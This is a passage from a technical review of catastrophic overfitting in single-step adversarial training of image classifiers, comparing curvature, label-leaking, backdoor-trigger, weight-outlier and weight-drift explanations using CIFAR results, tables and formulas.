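Zhao and colleagues connect these findings to two known ways of corrupting training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern called a trigger, such as a small sticker, to some training images and labels them all with one target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to the target class. Unlearnable data, mentioned earlier with planted features, keeps the true labels but has small label-dependent patterns in every image.

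On this view, all three are cases of "trigger overfitting", and catastrophic overfitting is a version of unlearnable data with a weak trigger. Zhao and colleagues support the comparison with three tests, mostly on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. They used RS-FGSM and FGSM-MEP, which starts each perturbation from a running average of earlier ones and penalises changes in the network's output.

#### Separate pathways

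If the network has a separate pathway for attack information, it might dominate the gradients from which FGSM computes its perturbations. Zhao and colleagues compared the perturbations for different classes before and after a collapse. At epoch 5, while training was stable, the classes had clearly different perturbation distributions. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the distributions overlapped and the measured distances between them were zero. Zhao and colleagues infer that a new pathway had come to dominate the gradient.

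This finding counts against the idea that the perturbation reveals the label. If perturbations for cats and dogs look alike, a network can't easily distinguish the classes using the perturbation alone. The label information could still be a small part of each perturbation that the comparison missed, or it could depend on the image. Zhao and colleagues favour the first explanation, saying that class-specific triggers contribute only marginally to the perturbations in FGSM-MEP. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that the perturbations no longer target features that distinguish the classes.

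#### Diverse predictions

The group's 2024 work proposed that attack features override the photograph's features. Zhao and colleagues now reject a complete override, because collapsed networks still classify clean and randomly perturbed images well. With FGSM-MEP, the final network scored 88.07% on clean test images, 88.34% on images with only the initial perturbation and 80.03% under FGSM, but 0.08% under AutoAttack. They conclude that the network either combines the photograph with the attack information or uses the photograph alone.

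These scores are consistent with the comparison to backdoors, since a backdoored network also works on clean images. But a network that had merely made FGSM ineffective should have the same scores, so they don't support the comparison over that explanation.

#### Universal class-specific triggers

The third test looks for a component that all perturbations for a class share. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average $\bar\delta_y$ of the perturbation signs for each class and added a term to the training loss:

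$$-\alpha\,\big\|\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell - \bar\delta_y\big\|_2.$$

The term rewards perturbations that differ from their class average, so it should discourage the network from relying on a shared trigger. Adding the term prevented the collapse with both methods, as the table shows for the final ResNet-18 networks.

| Dataset | Method | Clean (%), without → with term | AutoAttack (%), without → with term |
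|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 80.80 → 73.34 | 0.00 → 14.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-MEP | 88.07 → 59.69 | 0.08 → 22.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | RS-FGSM | 39.40 → 48.70 | 0.00 → 8.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-MEP | 67.40 → 42.69 | 1.00 → 11.39 |

Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the evidence is indirect. Pushing perturbations away from a class average also makes them more varied, which could help for other reasons. A control could replace the class averages with averages over random groups of images. The term as written also has no useful gradient, because the sign function is flat almost everywhere. Any working version must use a smoother function when computing the gradient, and that substitute could also regularise the network.

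Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations within a class were less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training, although a universal trigger should make them more similar. They suggest this is because PGD finds more meaningful directions, which members of a class would share. They did not extract the triggers or use them to cause a collapse on purpose, leaving both to future work.

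### Repairing a collapsed network

If collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should help. Zhao and colleagues waited for the network to collapse, trained it for one epoch on clean images, and then returned to fast adversarial training. In some versions, they first reset the early layers to random values. The table gives final accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 and the number of stable runs out of three. Where only one run was stable, the score evidently comes from that run.

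| Repair | RS-FGSM (%) | Stable runs | FGSM-MEP (%) | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tune all layers | 15.11 | 3 | 20.15 | 3 |
| Fine-tune early layers only | 0.00 | 0 | 20.75 | 1 |
| Reset and freeze early layers, fine-tune the rest | 15.22 | 3 | 20.78 | 1 |
| Reset early layers, fine-tune all | 15.28 | 3 | 21.04 | 3 |
| Same, with a limit on weight changes | 14.93 | 3 | 18.50 | 3 |

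Resetting the early layers made little difference compared with fine-tuning the whole network, which is hard to reconcile with a shortcut located mainly in those layers. Despite the stable runs in the table, Zhao et al. report that the benefit is short-lived and that collapse tends to recur. Training on clean images doesn't produce robustness, so the robust accuracy must come from the FGSM training that follows. The repair puts the network in a state where FGSM training works again, but the conditions that led to the first collapse remain. He et al. saw the same pattern when they set their high-variance channel to zero and resumed training. Robustness to PGD returned quickly and lasted for some epochs.

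For a more lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues looked at the weights. Collapsed networks had more outliers, meaning weights far from the average size in their layer, which recalls the large early-layer weights that the Sydney group found. For a layer with average absolute weight $\bar w$, they penalise each weight $w$ by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w + 10^{-5}} - 10\Big)\,|w-\bar w|.$$

The exponential almost eliminates the penalty on ordinary weights. It multiplies the penalty by about 0.007 for a weight that deviates by five times the average, by 1 at ten times, and by about 7 at twelve times.

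The penalty prevented the collapse in all three runs with each method. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.70% for RS-FGSM and 22.21% for FGSM-MEP, nearly the same as with the 2024 activation penalty (15.82% and 22.40%), and clean accuracy was slightly higher. An ordinary penalty on squared weights didn't prevent the loss of robustness, so the benefit seems to depend on targeting the outliers. But clipping the outliers at the same threshold only partly worked, and the network could still collapse again, which suggests that a few extreme weights don't form the whole attack pathway.

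The same penalty also made training succeed on unlearnable data, in which the images carried one pattern per class. This result is the best support for a shared mechanism. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Pattern strength | Ordinary training (%) | With outlier penalty (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50 | 86.71 | 86.95 |
| 6/255 | 10.05 | 86.48 | 86.89 |
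| 8/255 | 9.85 | 46.57 | 86.32 |

Zhao and colleagues explain the weaker result at 8/255 by arguing that a network can learn strong patterns without developing outliers. They see this as further evidence that catastrophic overfitting involves a weak trigger. Their explanation also means that outliers aren't a reliable sign that a network depends on a trigger.

### Planted by the experimenter or by the attack

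In unlearnable data and in the planted datasets of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, a person chooses the label-revealing pattern, which stays fixed throughout training. In self-fitting, the attack produces the pattern from the network's current weights, so the pattern can change after every update. Training can also change the network's gradients in ways that make the pattern easier to recognise.

The two accounts also differ on clean accuracy. Planted test images still carry the pattern, so a network that relies on it keeps its high clean accuracy. A perturbation that FGSM adds during training is absent from clean images, so relying on it should lower clean accuracy. He et al. use this to argue against the view that FGSM perturbations become meaningless after a collapse. If they were meaningless, training would resemble ordinary training with some noise, and clean accuracy should be high. It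 was 75.9% in their run at 8/255, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 94%. But the FGSM-MEP networks reached 88% after collapsing at 16/255, so the drop in clean accuracy varies a lot with the training method.

The random-label test, like the shuffled test set in the planting experiment, pairs a photograph with a pattern for a different class and checks which one determines the network's answer. Nobody seems to have run it on a network that collapsed because of planted patterns. After such a collapse, the FGSM perturbations no longer contained those patterns, but they could still have revealed the label in another form.

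### Whether a collapse needs leaked labels

Even if collapsed networks use the label information in perturbations, they might do so only because FGSM has already failed. Kurakin and colleagues provide some evidence that one-step training can fail without label leaking. Their network trained with the least-likely-class attack didn't leak labels, but it had almost no robustness to the multi-step version of that attack. At 8/255 it scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. They don't report a sudden fall, though, so the network may never have been robust to multi-step attacks.

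A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 could test whether leaked labels cause catastrophic overfitting. One could train at a budget where FGSM normally collapses, but compute each perturbation towards a randomly chosen class. A random target is better than the least likely class, which may depend on the true label. If accuracy under PGD first rose and then suddenly collapsed, leaked labels couldn't be necessary for the collapse. If training stayed stable, they would be a much more likely cause, provided that the new attack was as strong as FGSM.

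He and colleagues found that multi-step training can collapse too. At a budget of 16/255, networks collapsed when each step was 12/255 or larger, regardless of the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues saw no label leaking with multi-step attacks, but their steps were only 1/255. Running the random-label test every few batches during one of these multi-step collapses and during an FGSM collapse would show whether the network begins to follow the perturbation before or after it loses its robustness.

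## How these accounts relate to curvature

In every account so far, the network resists the one-step attack but not a stronger one. That can't happen if the loss is linear over the allowed perturbations, because FGSM would then already find the best perturbation. Every collapse therefore involves some curvature. It is unclear whether the curvature comes first or follows from something else, such as the features in the images or the label information in the attack.

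### The evidence for curvature

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that FGSM works well until it suddenly fails. Before the collapse in their CIFAR-10 run, PGD's extra steps raised the average loss to at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. In the epoch when gradient alignment fell to near zero, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions.

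Their clearest example is a network small enough to inspect, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Under FGSM training at a budget of 10/255, it collapsed in the same way as a ResNet, and one filter became a variant of the Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. A simple version multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels beside it. Its output is zero wherever the brightness is constant, but it amplifies very fine noise. If the centre rises by 1/255 and its neighbours fall by 1/255, the output is 8/255.

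The amplified noise changes which parts of the image affect the gradient. The network uses a filter's output on a patch of the image only if that output, plus a constant, is positive. For a network with one filter and equal weights on all patches, the alignment between an image $x$ and a noisy copy $x+\eta$ is

$$\cos = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_x\,n_{x+\eta}}},$$

where $n_x$ and $n_{x+\eta}$ count the active patches in each version and $n_{\text{both}}$ counts those active in both. Suppose the filter is active on 2 of 100 patches, and noise raises this to 50, including the original two. The alignment is then $2/\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 0.2$. The Laplace filter behaved much like this: it was inactive on most of the image until random noise activated it on nearly half of the patches. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, the network's alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71,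 about its level before the collapse.

They also explain why FGSM training works at first. They prove that alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide, randomly initialised network of this type, and it is close to 1 when the budget is small compared with the image. Alignment in a ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

The best evidence that curvature matters comes from experiments that prevent it with GradAlign, a penalty that adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 stayed robust at every perturbation budget tested, up to 32/255, and in runs as long as 200 epochs. GradAlign also prevented the collapse of two-step PGD training at 16/255, so the problem isn't limited to one-step attacks.

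The penalty doesn't always work, however. When Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths on the tissue images of PathMNIST, accuracy under PGD-10 never exceeded 8.65%. At two of those strengths, clean accuracy was also close to chance, so the networks had barely learned the task. On Tiny ImageNet, Kim and colleagues had already found that the penalty straightened the loss without restoring robustness. The results on ImageNet are even less clear. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at a budget of 6/255, networks trained with RS-FGSM lost alignment and robustness after three epochs while those trained with plain FGSM kept both, the reverse of the usual pattern on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat that comparison over several seeds.

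The curvature view also leaves the start of the collapse unexplained. Even in the four-filter network, it doesn't explain why training produced a Laplace filter. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

### Failures along the attack direction

Decision-boundary distortion and abnormal adversarial examples both require curvature, and the accounts based on them mostly describe it along one line. These accounts add detail about how the attack fails, but neither gives a separate cause of the curvature.

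They can also miss curvature in other directions. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is $(1,1)$ and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 100 along $(1,-1)$. If the curvature term along the attack is $-1$, FGSM moves to $(1,1)$ and raises the loss by 1, so the example is normal. But moving to $(1,-1)$, which is also within the budget, would raise the loss by 100. Gradient alignment would detect the problem because the gradient at $(0.5,-0.5)$ is $(51,-49)$, almost at right angles to the original. A network in this state could resist every FGSM step and still fail against PGD from a random start, as happened midway through the collapse that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed.

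Teymourian and colleagues use a related measure, PertAlign, which is the cosine between the loss gradients at the start and end of the attack step. For a small step of size $\alpha$ along the gradient sign $p$, they show that

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $(Hp)_{\perp g}$ is the part of $Hp$ at right angles to the gradient $g$. PertAlign falls when the gradient turns sideways, even if the loss still rises along the step, so it can react before any abnormal examples appear.

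### Possible causes of curvature

Only the planted-feature account has experimental evidence for a cause that comes before the curvature explosion. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed whether the curvature exploded by changing only the images. Their account therefore extends the curvature view rather than competing with it.

The four-filter network suggests one way image content might matter. A Laplace filter responds to fine detail, and removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 prevented a collapse at 8/255. Perhaps the filter first grows because fine detail helps predict the label, and only then disrupts FGSM. It could also grow because disrupting FGSM lowers the training loss, whether or not fine detail helps predict the label. Training the four-filter network on filtered images would help distinguish these possibilities.

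Under the label-reading account, curvature could result from a network first learning to recognise the perturbation, with the loss curving as that response grows. But a network can't fully exploit leaked labels without curvature, because a perturbation that makes the right answer more likely lowers the loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to a separate pathway for attack information that comes to dominate the gradient. That pathway would be a cause of curvature rather than an alternative explanation.

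The same applies to large early-layer weights, the shortcut that Lin and colleagues proposed. In the four-filter network, the Laplace filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the rest, so that example fits the weight-based account as well as it fits the curvature view.

### Predictions

The next table compares the accounts' predictions. The last row covers Pan's account, in which the weights drift into a collapse because the training loss barely changes as they move.

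| Account | What should change first | Effect of changing the images | What should restore robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Gradient alignment | Matters only if it changes the curvature | A straighter loss or a stronger attack |
| Distortion and abnormal examples | The loss along the attack direction | No clear prediction | Training on points where the attack works |
| Planted features | Joint use of fragile and robust features, then curvature | Can cause or prevent a collapse | Relearning the robust features |
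| Label reading | The response to the perturbation | Small, because the attack supplies the pattern | Removing the channels that detect the attack |
| Early-layer shortcut | Large weights near the input | No clear prediction | Weakening or resetting those weights |
| Weight drift | Agreement between FGSM and PGD, with little change in training loss | No clear prediction | Returning to an average of earlier weights |

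Recovery from catastrophic overfitting is weak evidence for any one account, because several can explain it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe an earlier method that switches to PGD training when it detects a collapse and returns to FGSM once the network has recovered. PGD would reduce the loss's curvature, but it would also force the network to relearn robust features and make any reading of labels from the perturbations useless. Teymourian and colleagues show a run in which the network collapsed, regained robustness and collapsed again. PertAlign fell, recovered and fell again along with it, but this doesn't show whether alignment or robustness leads.

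Zhao and colleagues found that one epoch on clean images made FGSM training work again for a while, which is harder to explain with a simple curvature account. Clean training usually leaves the loss sharply curved, so this repair should fail if curvature alone keeps a network collapsed. The repair makes more sense if clean training removes the network's dependence on the attack. Measuring the curvature immediately after the clean epoch would test this explanation, because even clean training might reduce the extreme curvature of a collapsed network.

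### Weight drift

Pan studied the path of the weights through a collapse in the plain FGSM runs described earlier, which used heavily smoothed labels. Pan measured the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation, whereas gradient alignment compares gradients at nearby points. But on a linear loss both attacks would move towards the same corner of the allowed cube, so a sharp fall in the cosine also points to curvature.

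The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness dropped sharply. Across checkpoints 100 batches apart, it then fell from 0.82 to 0.00 in a single interval, during which PGD-10 accuracy fell to 11% while clean accuracy rose.

A weaker signal appeared earlier, over the last 3,000 batches before the drop, as the variance of the cosine grew 150- to 280-fold and successive values became more strongly correlated. Systems approaching a sudden transition often show this pattern, known as critical slowing down. It mostly doesn't show up in measurements taken once per epoch. In the FastAT benchmark, similar statistics computed from such measurements gave a warning in only 3 of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs.

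About 16% of the initially robust validation images lost robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. Their median clean margin at the start of the measurements was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the loss distorts first around images with large gradients, since low-confidence predictions usually produce larger gradients. But it doesn't favour any particular account, because images near the boundary should fail first under almost any loss of robustness.

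Pan's most unusual evidence comes from an exponential moving average of the weights. After every update, training replaces the average $\bar w$ with

$$0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w,$$

where $w$ stands for the current weights. While the current weights collapsed, a network using the average kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then tested networks along the straight line between the two,

$$w(a) = \bar w + a\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

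for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. At each point, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and the training loss.

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed end than on average. On the six later paths, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%, and the steepest part of the drop began about 60–80% of the way along. Pan concludes that the collapse comes from random variation between batches, not from the network finding a better solution. This variation moves the weights in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't move them back.

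This led to a remedy that resets the weights to their average when validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined it with a different one-step method that penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none collapsed with them, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%. Timing mattered on one seed, where a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and gave 7.94%. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch on the same seed, without any detection, gave 49.99%, so the benefit comes from returning to healthy weights.

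### Testing the shortcut explanation

Pan's result challenges any account in which the network collapses because this makes training easier. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the collapse as a way to keep high accuracy without learning complex features, and Lin and colleagues describe it as reliance on weights that defeat the one-step attack. If the collapsed weights don't lower the training loss, it isn't clear why training would produce them.

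One possible answer is a small but steady push, and Pan's results suggest one. Pan describes the drift in plain FGSM training as biased, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Resets did little in that setting. One version ended at 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's averaged FGSM network, and a continuous pull towards the average ended at 0.00%. Pan assumes there is no persistent bias when arguing that averaging cancels the drift. That assumption may hold for the method used with the resets, but the flat paths came from plain FGSM training, where Pan says it fails.

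Even a weak bias can matter over thousands of updates. Suppose each update moves the weights along the harmful direction by an independent random amount, plus a constant push one fiftieth as large. Over $T$ updates, the random part typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ and the constant part in proportion to $T/50$. The two are equal after 2,500 updates, which is less than seven epochs in Pan's runs. The collapse came after about 20 epochs, so a nearly flat training loss doesn't rule out a pull towards the shortcut.

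The comparison along the path is also limited because each path starts at the averaged weights, which the optimiser never visited. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than the individual weights behind them. A collapsed network could therefore have a lower loss than the weights just before the collapse, even if its loss is no lower than that of the average. Interpolating between the unaveraged weights before and after the collapse would be a more direct test. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw suggests that the training loss can fall substantially, although their training set-up was different.

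Label smoothing may make the path look flatter than it is. With smoothing of 0.4 over ten classes, the lowest possible loss is about 1.4. If the measured loss includes this minimum and was around 2.0, a change of 7.5% would be 0.15, or about a quarter of the 0.6 that training can reduce. Robustness would still change more than the training loss, but by a factor of about three instead of ten.

The stability of the average also has a simpler explanation than cancelled drift, which is that the average changes slowly. With a decay of 0.9995, weights from before the collapse still make up 95% of the average 100 batches after the collapse begins. The average would stay robust through such a short collapse even if every update moved in the same direction. Pan's argument that the drift in the average shrinks as training continues holds for an average of independent steps, but the weights are the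 sum of those steps. In a simple random walk, the average position also moves further from the start over time, though more slowly than the current position. In the benchmark logs, the average later collapsed too in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs and in all 9 CIFAR-100 runs.

A weaker version of the shortcut explanation is still consistent with these results. The network may not gain much by collapsing, but FGSM training stops penalising the collapse. The loss under PGD should rise as the network loses robustness. The FGSM loss barely changes only because FGSM no longer finds the high losses that PGD finds, so Pan's account also depends on curvature.

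### The order of events

No study has measured all these changes in one run, but combining the batch-level studies gives an approximate timeline. It starts with the sharp fall in accuracy under PGD.

| When | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First epochs | Curvature rises under both FGSM and PGD training | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, measured once per epoch |
| Last 3,000 batches before the fall | Agreement between FGSM and PGD becomes less stable | Pan, two seeds |
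| Last 200–300 batches before | FGSM and PGD directions separate | Pan, three seeds |
| About 50 batches before | Gradient alignment and PertAlign begin to fall | Teymourian and colleagues |
| During the fall | PGD accuracy drops to near zero over 18 to about 250 batches | Lin and colleagues, Pan, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
| During or just after | Abnormal examples multiply | Lin and colleagues, Teymourian and colleagues |
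| After PGD accuracy reaches zero | Short FGSM steps become the strongest | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
| Later epochs | Predictions increasingly follow a random label in the attack | He and colleagues, measured once per epoch |

The timings differ partly because the experiments were set up differently. The 18-batch collapse came from RS-FGSM at 16/255, while the other batch-level runs used plain FGSM at 8/255. Pan used label smoothing, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used larger batches, so each epoch had 196 batches, compared with about 380 in Pan's runs. Teymourian and colleagues date the collapse from the point where FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separate, which may come before the steepest part of the fall. Pan also found that adding batch-level measurements changes the random numbers used in training, and therefore which seeds collapse.

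Depending on the study, abnormal examples and distortion appeared either as robustness fell or only afterwards. In both batch-level studies that tracked alignment or agreement between attacks, these measures began to change before robustness fell sharply.

The timeline doesn't show what makes alignment fall. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how networks use planted features only at the scale of epochs, and nobody has tracked the early-layer weights or the response to random labels through the last few hundred batches before a collapse. A network could start relying on a fragile feature, a few large weights or leaked labels during those batches without the existing measurements revealing it.
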